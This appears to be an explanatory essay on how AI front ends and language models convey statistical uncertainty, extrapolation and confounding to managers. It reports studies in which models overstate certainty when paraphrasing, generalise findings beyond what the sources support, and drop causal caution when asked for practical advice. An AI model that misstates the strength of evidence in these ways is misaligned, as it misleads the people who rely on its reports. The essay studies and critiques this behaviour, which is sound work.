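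An impersonal hedge is the natural way to express statistical uncertainty, because the uncertainty lies in the evidence. Such hedges had an effect in Kim and colleagues' study, where people in the impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the others, a significant difference. Impersonal and first-person hedges did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy. However, people wanted to use the system less when the hedges were in the first person, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave first-person hedges out.

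### Why "unlikely" means different things to different people

When a front end reports uncertainty, it often uses words such as "likely", which have no fixed numerical value. Readers supply one from the context and what they already believe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, tried to solve this by defining its terms: "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" means below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

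The IPCC's definitions of its probability phrases did not work well. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the scientists had meant. The public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Readings were closer to the intended meaning, and varied less, in the survey group that saw the numerical range beside each phrase than in the group that could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Changing the definitions to suit ordinary usage also helped, but the share of readings within the defined range rose only from 26% to around 40%. Budescu recommends always giving a range of numbers with the words.

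British participants in newer experiments came much closer to the official meaning. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, found that people took "unlikely" to mean 19% on average in one experiment and 24% in another. The earlier survey used sentences from IPCC reports, some of them long and about contested claims, so part of the misreading may have come from the sentences rather than the probability phrases. Individual readings in the newer experiments still varied a lot, with standard deviations of 13 and 17 points, so one person could easily take "unlikely" to mean 10% and another 35%.

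Phrases with similar numerical meanings can also leave different impressions. In one of these experiments, 48% of participants thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. "Unlikely" draws attention to reasons something won't happen, and "a small possibility" to reasons it might. A hospital manager could therefore react differently to "it is unlikely that the calls save less than they cost" and "there is a small chance that the calls save less than they cost".

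The same problem arises with phrases that chatbots use. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer given its opening words. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. Every reported figure is a multiple of 4%, so probably only about 25 people judged each phrase, but the 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which are near-synonyms, is still striking.

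### How a language model changes the certainty of what it rewrites

A language model that explains a statistical result has to put numbers it did not produce into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this task. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again. But their phrases were often out of order, for example when they called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did worse on certainty than on likelihood. Supplying the summary statistics did not fix the problem, so poor arithmetic was not the main cause.

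Most of the nine models were small, although GPT-5.4 was among them. The certainty test was also somewhat unfair, because it penalised models for leaving phrases unused. For events with a probability near one half, the predictions' margins of error ranged from about 3 to about 14 percentage points either way, so a model could reasonably have called none of these predictions "completely uncertain".

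A language model may change how certain a statement sounds, even when the source expresses its uncertainty in words. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Another model, checked against human ratings, judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Between 38% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings changed in certainty. For findings rewritten as news, the figure reached 75% for two of the models. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the rewrite gave it as the cause.

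Repeated rewriting made this worse for the medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five. Front ends that pass text from one agent to another might have a similar problem. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. The human raters often disagreed about which version sounded more certain, so many of the shifts were probably slight.

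Language models also tend to make claims broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that turned a result about particular patients into a general claim, changed it from the past to the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that aspirin led to more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin within 90 days of hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis. A summary by Llama 3.3 stated that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" and omitted the 90-day period.

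When summarizing medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek drew broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 per hundred depending on the model and prompt. For Claude models the excess was at most 20. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Some of the changes counted are minor, since few readers would be misled by "is associated with" in place of "was associated with".

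Some of the models in that comparison are now at least two years out of date, and newer ones look better on at least one related task. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything in 75 long answers, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did so seven times. But all the models left out relevant information, and the larger ones left out more. Omission alone can remove a margin of error, since a sentence like "Calls substantially cut readmissions" could pass a check for distortion, at least of the effect's size, and still leave out the interval.

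### Experts misread the numbers too

The manager might still misunderstand the interval even if it were printed. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, surveyed 257 academic economists, asking them to judge the chances of particular outcomes from the output of a regression, a standard method that fits a line to data to predict one quantity from another.

The working paper on the survey, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), describes a regression which estimated that each extra unit of X raised Y by about 1 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.936 to 1.067. One question was how likely a person with X = 1 was to have a Y above 0.936. The right answer was 51%, because individual outcomes were scattered very widely around the line. Of the economists who saw the results in the usual journal format, 60% gave an answer above 80%. They had used the margin of error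 for the average effect as if it described individual outcomes. Others who saw a regression with a much weaker fit gave similar answers.

The hospital manager could easily do the same. Suppose the true readmission rates are exactly 11.2% with a call and 17.6% without, and one ward phones 100 patients but not another 100 similar patients. The difference on that ward would fall outside 3.3 to 9.5 points about half the time, by chance. In roughly one case in twelve, the phoned patients would have more readmissions than the others. A manager who expected every ward to see a drop of 3.3 to 9.5 points might wrongly decide that the calls had failed.

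Only 9% of the economists whom Soyer and Hogarth invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for the profession. But the respondents were trained in statistics and had no time limit and all the information they needed. Adding a graph of the individual data points to the usual statistics helped a little, but around half of the economists still ignored the scatter. Those who saw only the graph gave the most accurate answers and finished faster, though many of them complained that they didn't have enough information.

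## Extrapolation: answers about cases the model has never seen

Even a manager who reads an interval correctly can be misled if the question is about cases unlike those in the data. A fitted model is a formula whose constants come from past cases, and it turns any inputs into a number, whether or not they resemble those cases. The result has the same units and number of decimal places as any other, and a language model can describe it just as fluently.

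Take an invented building manager with 40 weeks of heating records, all from weeks when the average outdoor temperature T was between 0 and 15°C. The best straight line through the records is:

heating use = 300 − 15T kWh a week

The manager asks a front end how much heating the building will use in a week at −15°C, and the formula gives 525 kWh. For a week at 25°C it would give −75 kWh, which is clearly impossible, but 525 kWh looks ordinary.

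A margin of error doesn't help much here. The usual 95% prediction interval for a single new week at temperature T₀ is:

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (T₀ − T̄)² / S)

ŷ is the prediction and n is the number of weeks, 40. The residual standard deviation s, 20 kWh, measures how far individual weeks typically fall from the line. T̄ is the mean temperature, 7.5°C, and S is the sum of squared deviations from that mean, 750. The multiplier t is about 2.02 for a 95% interval with this many weeks. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the scatter of individual weeks, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more further from the mean.

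| | Week at 7.5°C | Week at −15°C |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 187.5 kWh | 525 kWh |
| Last term under the root | 0 | 0.675 |
| Half-width of the interval | 41 kWh | 53 kWh |
| Interval | 147 to 228 kWh | 472 to 578 kWh |

The interval is only about 12 kWh wider on each side at −15°C, 15 degrees colder than any week on record. If the boiler can use at most 400 kWh a week, the whole interval is too high. The formula allows for error in the line's height and slope, but it assumes that the line continues beyond the recorded temperatures. More data of the same kind would make the interval narrower without making it more accurate. With 400 weeks and the same spread of temperatures, the half-width at −15°C would fall to about 41 kWh, but the interval would still be centred on 525.

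The building manager may well know the boiler's limit, and could catch the error if the answer mentioned that the coldest week in the data was at 0°C. If the answer leaves this out, the manager can't see that it assumes the straight line continues below that temperature.

### A forecasting model and its narrator

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations help readers judge a model's forecasts, including forecasts from abnormal inputs. The only readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

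The underlying model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. The team trained it on 140 weeks and tested it on 60. For each forecast they calculated SHAP attributions, which split a prediction into a baseline and a contribution from each input. An input's contribution is a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when that input is added to each possible combination of the others. For one week in November 2009, the baseline was 177.4 kWh. The time of year added 24.0, electricity use six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5, and the previous week's use subtracted 11.8. The other inputs nearly cancelled out, leaving a forecast of 175.4 kWh.

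GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned these figures into a short explanation for a lay reader. GPT-4o's explanation for that week ended with the advice "You can reasonably trust the prediction; consider a ±25 kWh margin." The household used 208.2 kWh, about 33 kWh more than the forecast.

The same two models then acted as judges, with instructions to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments:

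1. The judges estimated how large a forecast's percentage error was, choosing from four bands.
2. They did the same task, but some of them saw an explanation written for a different week.
3. The team changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same.
4. The judges studied five past forecasts with known errors, with or without explanations, and then estimated the error of a new forecast that had no explanation.
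5. The judges decided whether a forecast was reliable. Half of the cases had corrupted inputs.

In the comparisons below, the judges always had the inputs and the SHAP figures, so the only difference was the prose:

| Share of correct judgments | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Size of the error, with a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (right week), 45.8% (wrong week) |
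| 3. Effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Size of the error, after examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant, although the margins of error do not rule out a modest benefit. Three of the four tasks may also have been too hard for any explanation to help. The judges did no better than they would have by always choosing the 5–15% band, which was the right answer 48% of the time in the first two experiments and 45% in the fourth.

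The second experiment also measured confidence on a five-point scale. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with an explanation for the wrong week. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so most of the reassurance seems to have come from having some text to read. But the increases were small, and the one from the wrong week's explanation just missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, the judges' confidence tracked their accuracy somewhat better when they had explanations.

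For the fifth experiment, the team replaced the previous weeks' electricity use with values far too low for winter or far too high for summer. They reran the model and the SHAP calculation and had new explanations written. The explanations described how the model had arrived at its forecast from the false inputs, as if the inputs made sense. With these explanations, the judges caught half as many of the unreliable forecasts as they did without an explanation.

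The judges seem to have become more trusting in general. Explanations roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, whether its inputs were normal or corrupted. This looks like a small, statistically insignificant improvement when the inputs are normal, but it is a serious failure when they are corrupted. The explanation template may have contributed, because it always included the same accuracy figures, all from ordinary test weeks. As He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!*, a model's accuracy on a test set doesn't show how far to trust it on unfamiliar data.

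Most of the fall came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of the corrupted cases without an explanation and 29% with one. GPT-4o flagged 5% and under 1%. Both models are now old, and newer ones might notice the strange inputs when judging or when writing the explanation. The experiment is most relevant to companies that have one language model check another's report, and it can't show how a human manager would react. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people because they may be more easily swayed by fluent text. But someone who pays the household's bills might see at once that the January figures were impossible.

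### How people handle unfamiliar cases

Researchers have tested people on out-of-distribution cases, but mostly by showing them bare predictions or highlighted inputs instead of prose. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments. Everyone except a control group saw a simple model's prediction for each apartment. On ten apartments with typical layouts, those who saw the predictions were more accurate than the control group.

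The eleventh apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its formula added $350,000 per bathroom. The model helped people with familiar cases, but on this unfamiliar one it left them less accurate than people who had never seen a prediction, even after they corrected part of its error. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same pattern.

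People who saw the model's formula, which showed how much each feature added to the price, made larger errors on the eleventh apartment than those who saw only the prediction. The twelfth apartment, which the researchers invented, had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted $1.5 million, and people who saw its simplest formula estimated $1.48 million on average. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, when a message pointed out the unusual layouts, people who saw the formula no longer did worse than those who didn't.

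In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan ran three prediction tasks with 1,296 people each. Two tasks were about defendants: whether they would break the terms of their release before trial, and whether they would reoffend within two years. The models had learned only from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to them. In the third task, the model had learned to identify people's professions from longer biographies, and the unfamiliar cases were short ones. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. This is how accurate the models were, compared with people working without them:

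| | Model, familiar | People, familiar | Model, unfamiliar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The models lost much of their advantage over people on unfamiliar cases, so people had a better chance of improving on the models' predictions. But people with AI help did not significantly outperform the model alone on these cases in any task. Some participants could change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed, but this didn't make them any less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

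In the release task, people agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions for younger defendants than for older ones. The same difference appeared among people who never saw the predictions and could match them only by coincidence. The difference therefore probably arose because the model's errors about younger defendants were not ones people tend to make, rather than because people could sense when the model was extrapolating.

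The profession task did not show this pattern, and people agreed with the model slightly more on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short biographies left people less sure of their own judgment. Chiang and Yin (2021) found something similar in *You'd Better Stop!*. People relied on a model more on out-of-distribution cases, even though it performed worse on them, according to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). Cases that are unfamiliar to the model may often be hard for people too, which gives them more reason to want help.

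Newer experiments suggest that people have trouble switching between usual and unusual cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust an AI's predictions, where the best adjustment was larger for unusual cases. People who saw a mixture of both kinds adjusted them too similarly. Their adjusted predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

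A warning on the unusual cases reduced this distance by 35%, an endorsement of the usual ones reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. Both also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data. This is encouraging for front ends, because people can apparently use the information if they receive it.

### How software can detect unfamiliar cases

To give such a warning, the software has to recognise an unfamiliar case before anyone knows the right answer. There are three common approaches.

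The simplest check is to measure how far an input is from the training data. The building manager's −15°C is about five standard deviations from the mean temperature and well below the coldest week. Comparing each input with its past range would also have flagged all sixty cases of corrupted electricity data, because the code that corrupted them set the previous week's use about 20% below the lowest value in the data or 20% above the highest. The judges' prompts did not include that range.

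Density measures how many past cases lie near the new one, and can catch odd combinations of features. Many apartments have three bathrooms and many have 726 square feet, so the invented apartment could pass a check on each feature separately. Hardly any have both, so the density around it would be very low.

The third approach is to fit several models and see whether they disagree. A model made of decision trees predicts by averaging similar past cases. For a week at −15°C, it would predict roughly what the building used in its coldest recorded weeks, a little under 300 kWh, while the straight line predicts 525 kWh. The two models would nearly agree at 7.5°C, so the large gap at −15°C is a good indication of extrapolation. Neither figure is right if the boiler is running at its 400 kWh limit, but the manager would at least know to question the predictions.

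Disagreement between models is a useful warning only if they can be wrong in different ways. Two straight lines, each fitted to half of the 40 weeks, would typically differ by only about 30 kWh at −15°C, and both would be far too high.

All three approaches need a cut-off, which the data don't determine. In the heating example, the line could hold down to about −7°C, where it reaches the boiler's limit, but records from above freezing can't show this. A strict cut-off would flag a harmless week at −1°C, while a loose one might miss the week at −15°C. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system with an adjustable cut-off that hands every flagged case to a person. A company that uses a similar system has to decide how many needless referrals its analysts can handle. Choosing a cut-off gets harder as the number of variables grows, because with dozens of columns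 almost every case is unusual in some way, and most of these differences don't matter.

Published accuracy figures for detectors may overstate how well they can spot one slightly unusual patient. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports high accuracy for images, audio and motion data, but the detectors were separating familiar from unfamiliar datasets, which is probably easier. In an online study from the same paper, people were less willing to make a medical decision when the system displayed a low confidence score, which again suggests that people pay attention to such signals.

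A detector also can't detect differences in anything its inputs leave out. If the hospital's records don't include who lives alone, the software can't flag that most patients on a new ward do, even if phone calls work differently for them. Nor can it detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If the building's owner insulates the walls, a week at 5°C is still within the familiar range, but the old formula is wrong. Some models in finance and medicine failed this way after conditions changed. Only new outcomes can reveal such a change, so someone has to keep comparing predictions with what happened.

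Even a correct warning doesn't help if the decision-maker never sees it. A language model that summarises the warning along with other items may soften it or leave it out, as it may with a margin of error. Lukassen and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the warning separate from the explanation and showing it first.

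## Confounding: when an association is told as a cause

The front end told the hospital manager that phoning patients after discharge cut readmissions by 6.4 percentage points. Suppose the hospital also grades each patient's risk of coming back, and someone splits the same figures by grade:

| Readmissions | Phoned | Not phoned |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 64 of 800 (8%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
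| High-risk patients | 48 of 200 (24%) | 144 of 600 (24%) |
| All patients | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 176 of 1,000 (17.6%) |

The calls did nothing for either risk group. The 6.4-point difference in the totals comes entirely from confounding, because the nurses mostly phoned healthier patients. Low-risk patients made up 80% of those who got a call and only 40% of those who didn't. If both columns had the hospital's overall mix, which is 60% low-risk, each would have a readmission rate of 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 24% = 14.4%.

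The 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.5 points measures only sampling error, not confounding, and it excludes the right answer, zero. With 200,000 patients and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 6.1 to 6.7, and the manager would have more reason to feel sure of a wrong answer. Adjusting for risk gives an estimate of zero, give or take about 3.4 points.

### Why the records can't settle it

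A front end with access to the risk grades could find the problem in seconds. If the hospital never recorded the grades, its records would fit two explanations equally well, and no analysis of those records could tell which was true. The nurses may have phoned patients at random and prevented 64 readmissions per thousand patients, or they may have phoned the healthier patients and prevented none. *Exploring novel determinants of exercise behavior*, an observational study, notes that unmeasured confounders can bias a result however large the dataset is.

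Even the table split by risk shows the effect of the calls only if phoned and unphoned patients in each risk group would otherwise have fared alike. Within each group, the nurses may have given priority to patients who live alone and are more likely to be readmitted. Equal readmission rates would then mean that the calls had helped. An analyst can adjust for living alone too, if the records include it, but must still assume that patients with the same recorded details would have fared alike without the calls. Past decisions can distort predictions for a similar reason, as with the child-welfare hotline, or a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

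The hospital could avoid this problem by spending a few months choosing at random whom to phone. Apart from the phone call, the two groups would then be alike on average in everything, recorded or not.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

Without an experiment, an analyst can at least work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain the whole result. VanderWeele and Ding introduced a measure of this, the E-value, in 2016. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which here is the readmission rate with a call divided by the rate without one. As *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, a ratio below 1 has to be inverted first. The formula is then:

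E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the phone calls, the ratio is 11.2 / 17.6 = 0.64, and its inverse is 1.57. The E-value is 1.57 + √(1.57 × 0.57), or about 2.5. To explain away the result, a confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 2.5 with both the calls and readmission, after accounting for the variables the analysis already adjusts for. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

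Risk level passes this test. High-risk patients were three times as likely to come back (24% against 8%), and they made up 60% of the patients who got no call, compared with 20% of those who got one.

Analysts can also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, as in *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*. The interval for the hospital's risk ratio runs from about 0.51 to 0.79, and the upper end gives an E-value of about 1.8. A confounder that strong could make "no effect" a plausible reading of the data.

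An E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists. How reassuring 2.5 is depends on how the nurses chose whom to phone, and it isn't reassuring if they skipped anyone too ill to answer. The E-value also doesn't account for other problems, such as unrecorded readmissions to a different hospital. A front end could easily print an E-value beside every estimate, but a manager might mistake it for a quality score.

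VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers have misused the measure. But they also point to a sample of 69 papers from journals that had published E-values in other articles, and 52 of the 69 apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. An interface that raised the subject every time would do better than most of those papers.

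### What models write when the user wants advice

Language models can identify confounding, but their answers may not mention it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models on six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. In one, consultants' report-writing time had fallen by 40%, but their firm may have changed its workflow at the same time. In the academic version of each prompt, Okumura asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and in the practical version, for management advice. Each model received each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 trials.

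Claude Opus 4.7 scored the replies from 0 to 3. A reply counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation, and not just a vague "please consider carefully." In a separate run of the practical prompts, Okumura followed each reply with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

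| Share of cautious replies | Academic | Practical | Practical, after the extra line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Of the practical replies that had lacked caution, between 71% and 100% became cautious after the extra line, depending on the model.

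Okumura's explanation is that developers train models to be helpful as well as honest, and that a request for a plan of action prompts them to be helpful but less cautious. Earlier research found that people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations, and training on human feedback may teach models to give such answers. One line was enough to restore the caution, so the models were evidently able to express it.

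The experiment supports this explanation only weakly, because five of the six practical prompts left out the statistics. In one of them, the user said only that a supervisor had ordered the whole department to adopt generative AI, and asked how to draw up a plan, so there was no association to be cautious about. Only one of the 200 replies to these five prompts was cautious. The sixth prompt kept the 40% figure and ended with the question "How should we judge this?" Three of the models were cautious in all ten of their replies to it, and Gemini was cautious in four of its ten. Okumura attributes the difference to the open question, but the presence of data could explain it equally well.

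The academic prompt and the extra line both explicitly ask for causal scrutiny, so the high scores partly reflect the models' ability to follow instructions. The four models came from three companies with different training methods, but Okumura had no comparison that isolated helpfulness training, so its role remains a guess. All the scenarios come from one domain, and all the prompts were in Japanese. The scoring model was one of the four under test. Okumura checked its scores on only 50 replies, all written by that same model, and agreed with 90% of them. The study measured caution in the text of the replies, without having people read them or use them to make decisions.

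The hospital manager's case is closer to the prompt with the 40% figure, because a front end has access to the data. The low figures in the table are more relevant later, when the manager asks for help presenting the phone programme to the board and the evidence is no longer in the conversation. A front end could automatically add Okumura's extra line at that point.

A study by Isch, Dörr and colleagues is better evidence that the type of request matters, because the source material stayed the same. According to the news site Silicon Canals, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarised 100 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which capture a single point in time and generally can't establish causes. When the models were asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the real-world significance, every model's summaries contained unhedged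 causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When they were asked for caution, such claims appeared in an average of 5% of summaries. The plain-language result is a problem for interfaces designed to explain findings in plain language.

People overstate causes as well. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study which reports that an average of 46% of 194,631 cross-sectional articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cited. The strength of the causal wording differed from the cited research in 27.2% of guideline statements, and 34.9% of the recommendations differed in strength from the statements they were based on. Some of these differences may be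 justified, because guideline committees can draw on more than the cited study.

### How readers take causal wording

A careful front end might write that calls "are associated with" fewer readmissions. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments on what such phrases convey. Readers distinguished three levels of causal strength. They put direct statements such as "makes" or "increases" highest, "can make" or "can increase" next, and all the other phrases, including "might cause", "linked" and "associated with", together at the lowest level.

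Headlines that used "linked" or "associated" still suggested a cause. Fradera (2017), in *How much are readers misled by headlines*, reports that 71 participants read headlines and rated how far one thing caused the other. They gave direct causal statements 75 or more out of 100, and "linked" and "associated" about 50. Participants with more science education gave similar ratings. Changing "cut" to "are associated with" would therefore probably weaken the causal message to the hospital manager but not remove it.

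Prior knowledge could explain some of this, since people already have views about topics like breastfeeding and behaviour, which one headline covered. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, removed the influence of prior knowledge by using invented words. They showed people statements such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben" and asked which caused which. Depending on the wording, 82% to 94% of answers had the first thing causing the second. That question forced people to pick a cause, so another version added the option that a third factor was responsible for both. When the statement said only that one thing "is associated with" another, most people chose the third factor, but 47% still chose a cause. When it mentioned a higher or lower risk, the causal reading remained the most common. A cautious statistician would use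 this second kind of wording for the phone calls, reporting that they are "associated with a lower risk of readmission".

Isch and colleagues tested remedies on people as well as on models. They gave 1,105 American graduates real abstracts in different versions and asked most of them to summarise what the study had shown. GPT-4.1 summarised the same texts:

| Share of summaries with a causal claim | People | GPT-4.1 |
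|---|---|---|
| Original abstract, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, plus a note that the study couldn't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, plus the note and criticism labelled as AI feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Abstract rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The note alone had no statistically significant effect on people's summaries. It did make them less inclined to agree that the study provided causal evidence, though on average they still agreed. Rewriting the abstract was the most effective fix for people but the least effective for the model, so a company can't assume that a fix tested on a language model will work on its managers.

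The researchers also asked people, indirectly, whether changing one thing would change the other. None of the three remedies had a detectable effect on the answers. Managers act on beliefs like these, so the result is discouraging, although people may have answered mostly from what they already thought about the topic.

An explanation can also strengthen the causal impression. In a randomised study by Myint, Leek and Jager in a large online data analysis course, adding an explanation to the description of an analysis led to a 15.2% increase in readers who took it as causal, as quoted by the law blog Schachtman Law. A front end that adds "probably because nurses catch medication problems early" could have the same effect, even if the explanation is true of some patients.

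### Charts and warnings beside an answer

Charts can also make an association look like a cause. Xiong and colleagues, in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), presented the same data, for example on breakfast and school grades, in several forms. People gave text and bar graphs the highest causality ratings and scatterplots lower ones. Bar graphs usually combine many people into two groups, and this grouping seems to be what makes them look causal. When the researchers varied grouping and drawing style separately, people saw lines and dots as more causal than bars. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) notes that the illusion appeared with every type of chart, and that people tend to treat whatever variable divides the bars as the cause. A bar chart of the hospital's totals would have one bar for patients who got a call and one for those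 who didn't, so readers could take the call to be the cause.

Law, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, combined charts with written answers. Their mock system resembled a feature of the analytics program Tableau, which had linked high maths scores in Massachusetts to low rates of teenage pregnancy. Two hundred people read nine causal answers, three of them reasonable, three unreasonable and three hard to judge. Some saw only the claim. A second group also saw a scatterplot, a third saw the scatterplot and a description of the correlation, and a fourth saw both of these and a warning that correlation is not causation. These are their average ratings, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree):

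| | Claim only | With scatterplot | With scatterplot and description | With both and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable claims | 1.95 | 2.04 | 2.13 | 1.65 |
| Hard-to-judge claims | 0.04 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Unreasonable claims | −1.44 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.55 |

The scatterplot made doubtful claims more believable, although it showed only a correlation. The warning significantly lowered agreement with the reasonable claims but not with the others. This is useful because a reasonable claim can easily be false, as the one about phone calls was.

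However, the warning had no detectable effect in a second experiment, in which another 200 people saw only reasonable answers. Law and colleagues suspect that these people trusted the system more and ignored the warning. Modern front ends rarely give silly answers, so their users may be more like the people in the second experiment. The participants only read prepared answers and couldn't question the system. The data were also noisy; the researchers excluded 123 people from the first experiment for failing checks or writing gibberish.

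### Whether language models should supply causal assumptions

The hospital's totals can't show how the nurses chose whom to phone, so that information has to come from outside the data. One possible source is a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about hospitals and could suggest that healthier patients are easier to reach by phone. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models have shown promise in identifying causal relationships from this kind of background knowledge.

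Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should have no part in determining whether a causal link exists or which way it runs, even by giving a hint to a statistical method. They acknowledge that most studies of such hints report promising results, but argue that some of the prompts contained the right answers.

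Part of their case is theoretical. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable only from its direct causes:

Language model: P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Causal model: P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(X_n | causes of X_n)

Suppose rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, the rain adds nothing to a causal prediction of how people walk, but a language model still uses the word "rain" in its prediction. This argument supports a weaker conclusion than Wu and colleagues draw from it, because a model that predicts text in order can still learn causal facts from that text, and people also report causes one word at a time.

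Their objection to mixing a language model's hints with data is stronger. Many methods give each possible graph a score for how well it fits the data, then add a score for how well it matches the hints. Adding the two is legitimate in Bayesian statistics if the hints are expressed as real probabilities, but the hint score is usually a number produced by an arbitrary rule. The data score also grows with the number of records while the hint score doesn't, so the hints could dominate the result in a small dataset and have almost no effect in a large one, without anyone deciding that they should.

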